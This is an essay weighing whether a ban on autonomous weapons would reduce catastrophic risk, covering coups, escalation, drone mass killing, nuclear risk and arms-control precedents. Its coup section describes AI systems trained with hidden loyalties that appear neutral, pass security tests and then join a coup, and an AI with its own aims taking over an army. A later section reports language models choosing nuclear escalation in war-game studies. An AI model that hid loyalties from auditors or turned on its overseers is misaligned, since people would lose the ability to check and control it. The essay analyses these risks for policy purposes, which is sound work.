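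These cases show that a ruler may depend on the cooperation of armed people, but not that armed people will reliably defend democracy. Sudanese security forces killed more than 100 protesters within two months of al-Bashir's fall, and the generals seized power again in 2021. Bolivians still disagree about whether the removal of Morales was a coup. A government with machines that obey it would be safer from mutiny, which is an advantage if the government is decent.

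Refusal also has to spread to be effective. In 1989 the Chinese general Xu Qinxian refused to lead his troops against the protesters in Beijing. The government sent the troops under other officers, and the army killed hundreds of people, possibly more. Machines that always obeyed would remove the need to replace officers who refused.

In 2017, one of Bogosian's readers raised the problem of a leader who loses an election but won't leave, and still has the codes for an invincible robot army. The reader thought human guards would escort the leader out of the building, but the robots could remove the guards. The reader wondered about giving every citizen a cryptographic key to vote on what the robots do, but recognised that a majority might then send the robots after a minority.

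Bogosian answered that machines able to organise and lead large formations would probably have general intelligence, so people could demand that they also have decent moral judgment. Another reader objected that many narrow machines might do the job together without any of them being generally intelligent, much as soldiers already carry out small parts of a larger operation. Bogosian replied that it might then be easier to give each machine ethical rules for its limited task.

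Both of his answers assume that someone other than the would-be dictator decides how the machines behave. That may be true in a country where a parliament and courts can inspect the software, but it is unlikely where the ruler appoints the engineers. A machine could be capable of refusing an unlawful order and still obey because its owner wanted it to.

Replacing crews with machines specialised for fighting other armies might weaken a ruler by leaving fewer people available to suppress an uprising. For example, the crew of an air defence gun can leave it to guard the palace against a crowd, which an automatic gun cannot do. The shortage of people would not help protesters much if the ruler also bought small armed drones, which are well suited to streets and squares.

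### Amodei's worry about a single commander

In his essay, Amodei imagines an extreme form of this danger, in which a more powerful AI coordinates a "swarm of millions or billions of fully automated armed drones" across the world (SiliconANGLE, 2026). In remarks reported in March, he noted that soldiers can refuse orders that break the rules, and warned that a single leader might one day control 10 million drones (Business Today, 2026).

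At the $2,900 per drone that the Pentagon expects to pay in its small drone programme, 10 million drones would cost $29 billion, roughly half of what it requested for its autonomous warfare group. The real cost would be higher, because that price leaves out bases and maintenance and may not include much autonomy. A large state could still afford such a force, and a coup might need only a small fraction of it.

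Amodei had an interest in the question. He made his March remarks during Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon over autonomous weapons, and The Decoder notes that critics accuse the company of stoking fear to limit competition. But his motives do not change the fact that soldiers can refuse an order, and a defence company's chief executive who disagreed with him would also have an interest.

Amodei's proposals fall well short of a ban on research. The Decoder reports that he lists autonomous swarms among four technologies that could help autocracies oppress people, along with mass surveillance, personalised propaganda and AI strategic advice. He thinks democracies should use AI for defence in every way except those that would make them more like autocracies. He finds autonomous weapons a more complicated case, and worries mainly that too few people may have their "fingers on the button".

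To guard against someone using autonomous weapons in a coup, a country could require, say, five officials from different branches of government to approve any domestic use, and build the weapons so that they cannot be used at home without all five approvals. Engineers would have to do research to make this safeguard reliable. A research ban that prevented this work but left existing weapons in service could make a coup easier.

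### Coups with the help of AI

The most detailed analysis of this danger is *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of the research group Forethought. They argue that advanced AI could let a very small group, or even one person, take over an established democracy. They describe three mechanisms, which depend on autonomous weapons to different degrees.

In the simplest kind of AI-enabled coup, a head of state or military commander replaces people with AI systems that are loyal to him alone. Davidson and colleagues recommend building systems that obey the law and refuse to assist a coup, and ensuring that no single person commands enough military AI to carry one out. These safeguards limit how military AI is deployed and who commands it, and they would work even if research into autonomous weapons continued.

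A ban on production and possession would also help here, because the leader would still need soldiers. Piloted drones are a much poorer substitute for autonomous weapons for him than for an escaped AI, because flying 100,000 of them at once takes tens of thousands of pilots, who can refuse. The ban would offer less protection if he could quickly add software that replaced the pilots. A research ban might make that software take longer to add, but civilian work on computer vision would keep shortening the time needed.

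The people who build an AI system could also give it a secret loyalty, training it to appear neutral while it serves them, and it might pass the loyalty on to later systems that it helps design. Military robots with such a loyalty could pass their security tests and join a coup once deployed. Davidson and colleagues note that a few battalions have been enough for some coups, so the conspirators might not need to corrupt the whole force. The researchers want independent experts to audit AI systems for hidden loyalties, and governments to buy critical systems from several suppliers.

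A weapons ban would deprive a secretly loyal AI of a robot army, but the same AI might run a ministry's computers or advise its generals. Audits for hidden loyalties would cover those uses as well as weapons. The broad ban would probably permit research into detecting such loyalties, because that research is not meant to create a banned weapon. However, a government might find it hard to test the detection methods properly without building a few of the weapons.

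The remaining mechanism is exclusive access, in which leaders of an AI company, or officials who supervise it, might keep a far superior system for themselves and use it to plan strategy, hack computers, persuade people and design weapons. Davidson and colleagues mainly recommend giving several groups access to the most capable systems and strengthening government oversight. A ban on autonomous weapons would do little to prevent this kind of coup, since most of these methods involve no such weapon and people planning a coup have already decided to break the law. It might help slightly, because an employee who noticed secret weapons work would have a clear violation to report.

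Limits on command depend on the people whose power they restrict, a weakness that a production ban mostly avoids. If a president can dismiss the other four officials whose approval he needs, or order engineers to remove the lock, he controls the robot army. If the army doesn't exist, he has to build it first, which takes time and requires help from many people who might object. A ban on producing and possessing the weapons therefore has some value even where good rules of command are in place, but this argument gives much less support to a ban on research.

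A successful coup could also end in a loss of control. A leader who replaces his soldiers with AI has to trust it, because he no longer has enough people to overpower it if it turns against him. If the AI has aims of its own, it will already control his army and won't need to hijack one.

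## Whether autonomous weapons could cause a catastrophe through war or mass killing

Autonomous weapons could cause a great-power war or a massacre without general AI. A drone that recognises a tank and dives at it can run on a cheap chip, and a few thousand such drones on a tense border could start a war even if every frontier AI system stayed under control. The objection that companies would keep building frontier AI regardless of what armies did is therefore weak here. Governments decide how many autonomous weapons to put on a border, and a treaty could change that decision.

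Civilian research still supplies parts and software for weapons. This matters a lot for terrorist groups, which have to use what they can buy, but hardly matters for a war between great powers, which have their own arms industries. A ban on weapons research would not stop companies from building language models that could advise commanders in a crisis, because they would build those models for civilian customers anyway.

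### How autonomous weapons could start or widen a war

The most familiar argument is that leaders go to war more readily when fewer of their own soldiers will die. Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, made this argument in the institute's 2020 post, *Why those who care about catastrophic and existential risk should care*. He noted that the United States had shown little reluctance to carry out drone strikes in certain other countries. He also expected autonomous weapons to be harder for victims to trace, which would make an attack less risky for the attacker.

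In a comment on the post, Bogosian replied that a lower threshold for conflict does not necessarily mean more deaths. Small clashes might become more common but grow into wars less often, because a government has less reason to avenge a machine than a dead crew. In June 2019, after Iran shot down an American surveillance drone, President Trump approved strikes but called them off, saying that killing an estimated 150 people would be out of proportion to the loss of an unmanned aircraft. His reasoning fits Bogosian's view, although the loss of the drone still nearly led to an attack.

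Bogosian also asked how the weapons could make escalation more likely and still seem safe to their users. That can happen if users misjudge the risk. A general who sends drones across a border risks none of his soldiers that day, and may not foresee that the other side will retaliate with missiles a week later.

Speed is a more specific danger of autonomy. Suppose two rival fleets of armed drones patrol the same strait, and one drone mistakes a rival drone's sharp turn for the start of an attack and fires. The other fleet returns fire within a second. By the time an officer looks at a screen, hundreds of drones are fighting, though neither government has decided to fight.

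Something similar happened in finance on 6 May 2010, when automated trading helped push the Dow Jones index down by about 9% in an afternoon, with much of the fall in a few minutes. Prices began to recover after a Chicago exchange paused trading in an important contract for five seconds, but rival armies have no shared institution that could pause their weapons in this way.

Existing air defences show how a machine's mistake can kill people even with a crew in charge. During the invasion of Iraq in March 2003, an American Patriot battery classified a returning British Tornado jet as an incoming missile. The battery's crew had about a minute to decide, and they fired, killing both airmen. Britain was an ally, so no fighting followed, but shooting down a Russian jet by the same mistake during a crisis could be much more dangerous.

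Better engineering would prevent some of these mistakes, but Aguirre argued that armies will have a reason not to make their weapons fully predictable. A commander wants to know in advance what a drone will do, and the simplest way to ensure this is to give the drone clear rules, such as firing only at aircraft that come within two kilometres. An enemy who works out the rule can stay just outside that distance, or send a cheap decoy inside it to draw fire. The army then has to make the drone's behaviour more flexible, which makes it harder for the enemy to exploit but also harder for the commander to predict.

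Restraint can also be a disadvantage in combat, because a drone that waits ten seconds for a human to confirm an attack will often lose to one that doesn't. Aguirre therefore expected the danger to grow as the AI improved, since more capable weapons would be faster and more adaptable.

This is a plausible account of how fighting could start by accident, but a less convincing one of how it would become a nuclear war. Governments would still have hours or days to stop, and most border clashes don't become major wars. Bogosian also pointed out that people have a poor record of predicting the effects of new military technology. Aguirre agreed, but thought that was a reason for caution.

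### How many deaths to expect

Aguirre's case is based on expected deaths, the number of people an event would kill multiplied by its probability. Suppose a war between human armies would kill N soldiers and has a probability p of leading to a nuclear war that kills M people. Replacing the soldiers with machines saves N lives but changes that probability to q. The replacement increases expected deaths if (q − p) × M is greater than N. If N is 20,000 and M is 4 billion, an additional 1 in 200,000 chance of nuclear war would cancel the benefit.

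Aguirre then estimated the effect for the whole world. He cited estimates that put the chance of a nuclear war between major powers at 0.5% to 20% over the next few decades, and thought such a war would kill 1 billion to 7 billion people in its first year. If autonomous weapons raised the probability by a tenth, say from 10% to 11%, they would cause between 500,000 and 140 million expected deaths. (The post rounds the upper figure to 150 million.)

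Bogosian compared this with the lives that automation might save. About 87,000 people a year were dying in conflicts involving states, so cutting that number by 25% for 30 years would save about 650,000 lives. The table compares the two estimates. Its last column gives the relative increase in the probability of nuclear war that would offset the lives saved.

| Chance of nuclear war | Deaths in the war | Expected deaths if the chance rises by a tenth | Increase that cancels 650,000 lives saved |
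|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 1 billion | 500,000 | 13% |
| 10% | 4 billion | 40 million | 0.16% |
| 20% | 7 billion | 140 million | 0.05% |

Bogosian suggested the middle row himself. He accepted that a 10% increase would outweigh the lives saved but thought 10% was too pessimistic. Later in the exchange, he wrote that the risk of escalation to nuclear war now seemed much more important to him than some of the direct effects.

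The number of soldiers saved therefore matters much less than how autonomous weapons change the probability of nuclear war. In the middle row, raising that probability by 1% adds 4 million expected deaths. If autonomous weapons instead lower it by 1%, because governments don't avenge machines, they prevent the same number of expected deaths in addition to saving the soldiers. Aguirre chose 10% only as an illustration, and nobody has good evidence about the size of the true change or whether it is positive or negative.

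The other inputs are uncertain too. Bogosian's 25% may be optimistic, because in Ukraine drones have taken over some dangerous jobs but have also caused a large share of the casualties. Aguirre's death tolls depend partly on nuclear winter, in which smoke from burning cities would theoretically block sunlight and cause a worldwide famine. Scientists disagree about how severe it would be.

Even without a famine, a nuclear war could kill a great many people. The American war plan of 1962 would have killed an estimated 285 million people in the targeted countries alone, according to *Military Artificial Intelligence as a Contributor to Global Catastrophic Risk* (Maas, Lucero-Matteucci and Cooke, 2023). With that death toll, raising a 10% chance of war by about 2% would still cancel out the lives saved.

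### What a ban would do about escalation

Neither version of the ban would do much to stop countries from waging war with fewer soldiers at risk, because remotely piloted drones also keep soldiers out of danger. Aguirre accepted that piloted drones would offer most of the advantages of autonomous weapons, at least for the United States.

A ban could do more about speed, depending on which weapons it covers. The narrow ban would still let two armies station autonomous weapons opposite each other if they were built to attack vehicles, ships or other drones, and these are the kind most likely to trigger each other. The broad ban would remove nearly all of these weapons but leave missile defences such as the Patriot.

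Either ban would also need the rival powers to join, and the United States and Russia oppose binding rules. They might find narrower agreements easier. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed on rules for warships and aircraft that met at sea, including a rule against simulated attacks. Similar rules could keep autonomous patrols apart or require a hotline between their commanders. A ban on research alone would leave the existing drones on patrol, perhaps with less testing.

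### Mass killing with cheap drones

Aguirre estimated the cost of a mass killing with small drones that each carry enough explosive to kill one person. He thought mass production could bring the price down to $100 per drone. If half of them succeeded, the drones would cost $200 per death, which he doubled to allow for delivery. At $400 per death, killing 100,000 people would cost $40 million and take 200,000 drones. He thought that many drones might fit in one large shipping container.

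By comparison, he estimated that a 100-kiloton nuclear weapon would kill about 200,000 people in central San Francisco. Maas and colleagues put the price of an American Minuteman missile with three warheads at $48.5 million, so drones would save little money for a state that already has nuclear weapons. They would be more attractive to a government that can't get uranium or plutonium, or that wants to kill one ethnic group without destroying the city.

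Bogosian doubted that such an attack would work. He noted that a $100 drone could fly only about 100 metres, while consumer drones with a range of several kilometres cost hundreds or thousands of dollars. At 20 kilometres an hour, drones released from a single container would take half an hour to reach people 10 kilometres away. The explosions would alert everyone nearby, and most people would already be indoors or in a vehicle. The drones' batteries would soon run out. He also thought only a state could build hundreds of thousands of autonomous drones.

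Aguirre answered that weapons would improve, and that defending every street and market would be very expensive. He agreed that small states were a much greater danger than terrorist groups acting alone, but warned that states sell weapons and lose control of them.

The war in Ukraine has since shown that Bogosian was too pessimistic about range, since small attack drones now commonly fly 10 kilometres or more. Attackers can also bring drones close to the target before launching them. In its June 2025 attack on Russian air bases, Ukraine's security service hid 117 drones in lorries, drove them deep into Russia and launched them near the bases. The operation still took a state agency about a year and a half to prepare.

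Prices remain far above Aguirre's estimate. A typical Ukrainian attack drone with one of the Pentagon's guidance kits would cost about $2,000. Researchers at the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank, estimated in early 2025 that 60% to 80% of Ukraine's small attack drones did not reach their targets. At a 30% success rate, and with the same doubling for delivery, each death would cost about $13,000, and 100,000 deaths would cost about $1.3 billion. An attack on civilians might succeed more often because they have no jammers, but many would be indoors.

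Kherson, a Ukrainian city across the river from Russian positions, provides some evidence about how well shelter protects civilians from drones. A United Nations inquiry found in May 2025 that Russian drone pilots had deliberately hunted civilians in and around the city, killing almost 150 people in less than a year. Residents stayed indoors, and workers hung nets over the roads. These measures probably saved lives, and people could keep them up for months, though they severely disrupted ordinary life. But each Russian drone needed a pilot, so we can infer little from Kherson about what 100,000 autonomous drones would do in one night.

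### Why a swarm would probably fall short of a global catastrophe

Maas and colleagues define a global catastrophe as at least a million deaths across several regions of the world within a few years. They conclude that swarms of autonomous weapons are unlikely to reach that scale in the near future. A terrorist group could hardly prepare such an attack unnoticed, and a state would struggle to buy and deliver enough drones. States that want to kill on that scale also have other weapons. The researchers accept that a swarm might kill as many people as the Hiroshima bomb, which killed at least 140,000.

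Their point about production now looks weak. They cited a 2019 forecast that the world would buy about 2,000 military attack drones over the following decade. Ukraine's defence ministry bought around 1.5 million small attack drones in 2024 and planned to buy about 4.5 million in 2025. Killing a million people would take 2 million drones at Aguirre's success rate and over 3 million at 30%. A determined state could probably make that many, but delivering them to cities in several regions before people took shelter or the victims' armies struck back would be much harder.

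A state that commits genocide within its own territory does not face the problem of delivery, and Maas and colleagues list this among the cases that need more research. In Rwanda in 1994, killers with machetes and small arms murdered at least half a million people in about 100 days. By one estimate, around 200,000 people took part. A government with autonomous weapons might need only a few hundred people. This possibility is the strongest reason to worry about mass killing, even though a genocide in one country may not amount to harm to civilisation.

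The narrow ban suits this danger because it covers exactly the weapons that find and attack people. A government could still use piloted drones, but it would again need many people willing to kill. The ban would also leave terrorists fewer autonomous weapons to steal or buy, but neither it nor a research ban would stop a group from making its own out of a few hundred civilian drones.

### AI near nuclear weapons

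Maas and colleagues think AI is much more likely to contribute to a global catastrophe through nuclear weapons than through autonomous weapons. Nuclear arsenals already exist and can kill hundreds of millions of people, so AI would only have to make someone more likely to use them.

The most obvious danger is that a state lets a machine decide to launch nuclear weapons. The Soviet Union came close with its Perimeter system. Once switched on in a crisis, it could launch the country's missiles almost automatically, with a few human operators still involved, if it detected a nuclear attack and lost contact with the Kremlin. Maas and colleagues found little sign that states want to go further. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) reports that seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have promised in some form to keep humans in control of decisions to use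 nuclear weapons. The other two are Israel and North Korea.

AI could also make human decisions worse. In September 1983, a Soviet warning system reported five incoming American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, had only minutes to judge the report and correctly guessed that it was a false alarm. Faster weapons and analysis could leave an officer in his position even less time. Maas and colleagues also worry about forged evidence, failures in power grids and other systems that nuclear forces depend on, and AI-assisted cyberattacks on command networks. A third country might even carry out such an attack and make two rivals blame each other.

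Better surveillance could also make nuclear war more likely. Nuclear-armed submarines discourage a surprise attack because an enemy can't find and destroy them all, so the country that owns them could always strike back. If cheap autonomous vessels, even unarmed ones, could follow the submarines, that country might fear losing them and feel pressure to fire first.

A ban on autonomous weapons would do little about most of these dangers. The CCW covers conventional weapons, so a protocol to it would not stop a state from automating its nuclear launches. Both versions of the ban would allow unarmed vessels that track submarines. The broad ban would forbid armed vessels that attack submarines without approval, but the narrow ban would allow them because a submarine is a military object.

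### How language models behave in simulated crises

A leader in a crisis might also ask a language model for advice, and several groups of researchers have tested what it might recommend. In 2024, Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues had five models run eight invented countries for 14 simulated days, choosing actions that ranged from negotiation to a nuclear strike. According to a summary by Jensen and colleagues, most of the models escalated, some fell into arms races, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. The escalation was sudden and followed no reliable pattern.

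In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) tested newer models in longer crises. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played in pairs as the leaders of two nuclear-armed states, in 21 games totaling 329 turns. In each turn, both models assessed the situation and predicted the other's move. Each then announced an intention and chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The 30 options ran from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

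In 95% of the games, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are smaller and meant for the battlefield. In 76%, at least one side threatened a strategic nuclear strike or went further. The models never chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when they were losing. When one side made a nuclear threat, the opponent backed down only about a quarter of the time.

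GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of games without a deadline but in every game with one. Payne cautions that only some scenarios had deadlines, so other features of those scenarios may have contributed to the difference.

The simulation also included accidents, in which the program replaced a chosen action with a more aggressive one and told only the side responsible. Accidents happened in 86% of the games. All-out nuclear war occurred three times, and in two of them an accident had turned a lesser nuclear action by GPT-5.2 into a full attack. An autonomous weapon that fired by mistake could similarly lead an opponent to think the attack was deliberate.

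These results don't show that the models are more warlike than people would be in the same game. Payne had no human players for comparison, the game rewarded gains in territory, and some scenarios included a warning that a player's opportunity might not come again. Jensen and colleagues cite an earlier study that compared models with national security experts in a war game between the United States and China without nuclear options. It found that the models could be more aggressive.

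Jensen and colleagues used a simpler test with far more answers. They wrote 151 scenarios about nuclear policy, 76 of them about escalation, and varied which country the model was advising. Eight models answered each of the resulting 9,514 questions five times. The models recommended using nuclear weapons in under 2% of their answers about escalation, and either using or threatening to use them in 8% to 23%, depending on the model.

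This figure is much more reassuring than Payne's 95%, but the two measure different things. Payne counted whole games, which averaged about 16 turns for each of two players. If each decision had an independent 2% chance of nuclear use, nearly half of such games would include it. A model that seems restrained in a single answer could therefore be dangerous in a long crisis. The game's design and the choice of models probably explain the rest of the gap.

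The models' answers also varied between runs. All five runs gave the same answer on only 43% of the escalation questions, and on 24% a model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. On average, the models chose to threaten or use nuclear weapons 31% of the time when advising North Korea but only about 10% when advising the United States. Jensen and colleagues note that some of this difference may reflect real differences in strategy.

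The language a model reasons in can affect whether it chooses a nuclear strike. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, Touchent (2026) gave nine models a single move in a board game where a nuclear launch guaranteed victory without retaliation. When its side was already winning easily, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 40% of runs in English and in none in Japanese. Five other models launched in most runs whatever the language. The instructions told the models to win and did not mention civilians, so the launch rates are weak evidence of what models would advise in a real conflict. The difference between languages is more informative, because a government that tested a model only in English could misjudge how it would behave in Japanese.

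All of these experiments used models that companies have since replaced, and newer ones may behave differently. Still, the unstable answers are a good reason for officials not to rely on a model in a nuclear crisis without first testing it repeatedly, in the form and language in which they will use it.

Neither version of the ban would cover such a model, since both leave out advisory systems. A ban might lead armies to use these systems more, as a substitute for weapons that pick their own targets.

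## Whether a weapons treaty would help states agree on limits to advanced AI

Even a ban that didn't slow AI research might make a catastrophe less likely if negotiating it taught governments how to agree on limits to AI more broadly. Aguirre made this argument in 2020 in *Why those who care about catastrophic and existential risk should care*. He called the governance of autonomous weapons "a dry-run, and precedent" for governing general AI, meaning AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do.

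A treaty banning a weapon that no army had planned to build would save no lives directly, but the diplomats who drafted it would learn how to define software in a treaty, and they could use that skill in talks about frontier AI. The objection that companies would continue their research regardless therefore doesn't refute Aguirre's argument.

### Why autonomous weapons might be good practice

Aguirre lists seven ways in which the problems posed by autonomous weapons and general AI are alike. In both cases, competitors have reason to hurry, national governments are likely to take part, and people are likely to keep their work secret. Armies will certainly help develop autonomous weapons and may help develop general AI. It can be unclear who is responsible for what the machine does, and people may be unable to predict or control it. Finally, early versions are dangerous because they work badly,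 as when a drone mistakes a tractor for a tank, while a later drone might kill so efficiently that its owner could threaten a whole city.

He also thought autonomous weapons gave military powers their easiest chance to reach an agreement. Few manufacturers were making money from the weapons a treaty might prohibit, and AI researchers overwhelmingly opposed an arms race in them. When leading researchers voted on the Asilomar Principles, a set of guidelines for AI from 2017, the principle against such a race got the most support. In a European poll commissioned by a campaign against the weapons, 73% of people favoured a treaty, but Aguirre warned that the public knew little about the subject.

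Agreements on civilian AI were easier to reach, which is why bodies such as the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries that sets standards for AI, leave out military matters. But Aguirre expected the most dangerous kind of race for general AI to be about military power, so he wanted governments to practise reaching agreement on a subject their armies cared about.

Aguirre expected a weapons treaty to give governments institutions and experienced staff, and thought rivals who had kept one agreement might trust each other more when negotiating the next. The treaty would also draw "at least some line" between decisions that people may and may not delegate to machines. States that had agreed that a machine may not decide to kill a person might find it easier to agree that it may not launch a nuclear missile, or design its own successor without human approval. He also hoped that officers who learned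 how unpredictable AI weapons are would be more cautious about other AI.

A purpose-based prohibition would carry over less well to frontier AI, because companies build it for peaceful purposes. A limit on the computing power used to train AI systems, for example, would have to apply regardless of the system's intended use. States can also promise not to buy a weapon, but to limit frontier AI they would have to restrain private companies, including some of the most valuable in their economies.

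### What Aguirre's readers objected to

Bogosian accepted that autonomous weapons could provide useful practice, but concluded that a complete ban would waste that opportunity. An army that builds such weapons has to learn how to make AI reliable when lives are at stake. He wanted to prepare for developing general AI safely, and thought a ban on autonomous weapons would instead lay the groundwork for banning general AI.

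Aguirre replied that he meant a different kind of practice, agreeing with rivals on which decisions machines may make. Hardly anyone wanted to ban every autonomous weapon, so engineers could still practise on defensive and non-lethal ones. That answers most of the objection, since even the broad ban allows missile defences. Someone who thinks states should stop the development of general AI would not share Bogosian's worry.

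Bogosian also asked whether the 1997 landmine treaty, which technically bans one kind of autonomous weapon, had taught anything useful for general AI. His own answer was "I don't know. Maybe." Aguirre considered it the wrong comparison and preferred the Biological Weapons Convention, from which he thought people had learned something about governing a dangerous technology. He did not say what they had learned, but his choice makes sense because the United States, Russia and China have all joined the biological treaty and none has joined the landmine treaty, so only the biological one is an example of agreement among the largest military powers. Aguirre also thought that the biotechnology industry was better off without a reputation for making horrifying weapons.

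However, the United States had already given up biological weapons in 1969, partly because its leaders saw little military use for them. The Biological Weapons Convention therefore shows that great powers can jointly renounce a weapon they don't much want.

Armies now want autonomous weapons a great deal. Bogosian predicted in the same discussion that agreement would get harder as the weapons became more useful in battle, and that defence companies might lobby for them. The Pentagon's drone budget and Russia's position in Geneva suggest he was right. Ukraine's willingness to accept a protocol during a war is evidence against his view, but a treaty on these weapons no longer looks like the easiest one to agree on.

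Another reader gave at least a 30% chance that the first powerful general AI would come from attempts to do science or sell profitable services, and doubted that treaties about warfare were the right tool for that case. Aguirre agreed that work on weapons would then be less relevant and work at bodies like the OECD more relevant. He wanted to prepare for several possibilities because nobody knew which would happen. His concession matters more now than in 2020, since companies selling services have built most of the leading systems. But their governments have also become much more involved, so military rivalry could still shape an agreement on frontier AI.

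The same reader feared that a weapons treaty would use up states' and companies' goodwill toward global rules on AI. Aguirre saw no reason to think goodwill was limited, and expected each agreement to make others easier. But he admitted that goodwill might work like political capital, which a party can use only once. If he had to choose, he would rather have a sensible treaty on powerful AI than one on weapons.

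The reader then explained that he meant goodwill between regulators and the people they regulate. He argued that a company forced to obey a pointless and costly rule about military software would resist the next rule, even a good one. This could happen, but neither version of the ban would cost a frontier AI company much. The attention of diplomats who understand AI may be scarcer than goodwill, especially in small countries.

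Another critic thought the campaigners had not shown that any particular law would do good. He pointed out that laws have to be simple and hard to evade, that bad ones are difficult to repeal, and that people who campaign for a bad law lose the trust they will need later.

Aguirre answered that armies will adopt some rules about autonomous weapons whatever diplomats do, and that an international agreement makes better rules possible because a government may be willing to give up a weapon only if its rivals do too. He added that arms control treaties mostly bind armies and put few limits on industry. He is right about that, but he doesn't show that a good rule exists. The ICRC's 2026 proposal partly fills this gap with exact wording on weapons that target people, but the wording doesn't settle how much thought a person must give before approving an attack.

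### Whether one arms control agreement leads to another

The standard example of a treaty that led to others is the Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed to stop testing nuclear weapons in the air, in space and under water. They could still test underground, and France and China did not take part. *Limited Test Ban Treaty Turns 50* (Kimball and Boese, 2013) described the treaty as a tentative first step.

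U.S. Mission Geneva's *Milestones in U.S.-Russian Arms Control* (2012) calls the test ban a precursor to the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, under which most states promised never to acquire nuclear weapons. The later treaty's preamble mentions the test ban. According to the Nuclear Museum, the US State Department accepts that the test ban had little practical effect on nuclear weapons development but considers it an important precedent for arms control. Aguirre hopes for almost exactly this kind of treaty, one that makes the next treaty possible even though it hardly restrains the weapons.

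Negotiators also improved their methods from one treaty to the next. The United States and the Soviet Union checked their first limits on nuclear arsenals mostly with satellite images, and later treaties added on-site inspections, according to *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023). In 1987, the political scientist Joseph Nye examined five areas of the two countries' nuclear relationship and found that learning and shared rules influenced each other, though the two governments learned more in some areas than in others.

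The Biological Weapons Convention, Aguirre's preferred example, also led to another treaty. In it, states promised to keep negotiating about chemical weapons, and 21 years later, in 1993, they opened the Chemical Weapons Convention for signature, with the inspections that the biological treaty lacked. If frontier AI is developing as fast as its makers believe, a treaty on advanced AI that came two decades after one on autonomous weapons would be too late.

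A sequence of treaties doesn't prove that the early ones caused the later ones. Two countries whose relations are improving may sign several in a row even if none makes the next more likely. The test ban came less than a year after the Cuban Missile Crisis, and fear of another crisis could explain both the ban and the treaties that followed. CSBA's *Future of Arms Control In Its Past* notes that large cuts in nuclear arsenals became relatively easy to agree on once the Soviet Union collapsed. It attributes the end of this "golden age" partly to the long decline in relations between the United States and Russia.

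States also sign treaties for selfish reasons. *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) argues that successful agreements have served several purposes at once, including gaining an advantage over a rival. A government that accepts a weapons treaty because it expects its rival to lose more has not shown that it will cooperate on AI.

A partial treaty can even reduce the pressure for a complete one. Public alarm about radioactive fallout pushed governments into the talks that produced the 1963 Limited Test Ban Treaty, but moving tests underground removed most of the fallout. Hundreds of underground tests followed, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists (2013), and governments did not finish a treaty against all nuclear tests until 1996. It is still not in force. Atomic Archive's *Limited Test Ban Treaty* argues that the 1963 treaty indirectly fed the arms race by keeping the public unaware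 of the size of the world's stockpiles. A treaty on "killer robots" could similarly weaken public interest in limits on frontier systems if voters concluded that governments had dealt with dangerous AI.

Governments can also lose what they have learned. *Rethinking the Unthinkable* (2019) claims that American opponents of arms control deliberately eroded the expertise and political support it depends on. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) cites several cases of states abandoning nuclear treaties, including the American withdrawal from limits on missile defence and North Korea's departure from the Non-Proliferation Treaty. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear arsenals, expired in February 2026. When Trump, Putin and Xi met that November, they agreed only to keep discussing nuclear risks, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin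 but offers few results* (2026).

Frontier AI may be easier to limit than drones in one respect. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020) observes that agreements are harder to maintain when many parties can get the technology, and that some treaties collapsed as more countries acquired it. This problem applies strongly to cheap autonomous drones and, for now, less to the most advanced AI, which needs enormous data centres.

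History therefore supports a modest version of Aguirre's claim. Earlier treaties gave later negotiators wording, methods and trained people, which helped once their governments wanted another agreement. There is much less evidence that the earlier treaties made governments want another agreement.

### What the talks in Geneva have taught

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for twelve years without producing a treaty, so they have mostly gained practice in negotiating. That practice has had some value, because the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons agreed on common elements, and many foreign ministries now employ people who have spent years debating what human control of a machine means.

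The slow pace of the talks is discouraging, though. Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* reports that after the November conference, Brazil's ambassador, Federico Meyer, complained that the technology was moving faster than diplomacy. When the talks began in 2014, researchers were excited that AI could recognise objects in photographs, and by the time the diplomats had a provisional description of an autonomous weapon, AI agents were hacking into companies. A group that needed twelve years to describe one type of machine would struggle to keep a treaty on frontier AI up to date.

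Part of the delay comes from the CCW's consensus rule. Negotiators on frontier AI could avoid that rule because most of the leading companies are in the United States and China, so an agreement between those two governments would cover much of the problem. Other countries would have good reason to resent having no say in the agreement.

Failed talks can set a precedent too. The states that opposed binding rules in Geneva have faced no obvious consequences, which may encourage them to refuse again in talks on frontier AI. The talks may also have damaged the forum. According to Anews, procedural disputes prevented the November conference from reviewing how states were carrying out the CCW's existing rules, at a time when wars were killing more civilians.

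If autonomous weapons are the easiest case and states still can't agree on them, the prospects for limiting frontier AI are poor. But weapons may not be the easiest case, because militaries can expect to gain from better drones, while no government gains from an AI system that nobody controls. Governments may therefore have a stronger shared interest in preventing a loss of control than in limiting weapons, at least if they believe such a loss could happen.

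### Direct efforts to limit frontier AI in 2026

The United States and China began to talk about advanced AI without waiting for a weapons treaty. Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that in September they agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" by November. According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent expected the two sides to share ways of testing advanced models before release and to set up a direct channel for warning each other of serious incidents. The channel resembles the hotline that Washington and Moscow agreed to set up in 1963, a few weeks before the test ban.

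Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, during the CCW conference in Geneva. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. In the Chinese state news agency's vaguer account, which appears in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), Xi said that the two countries should work together to keep AI under human control. Trump also announced "joint guardrails" on AI but gave no details.

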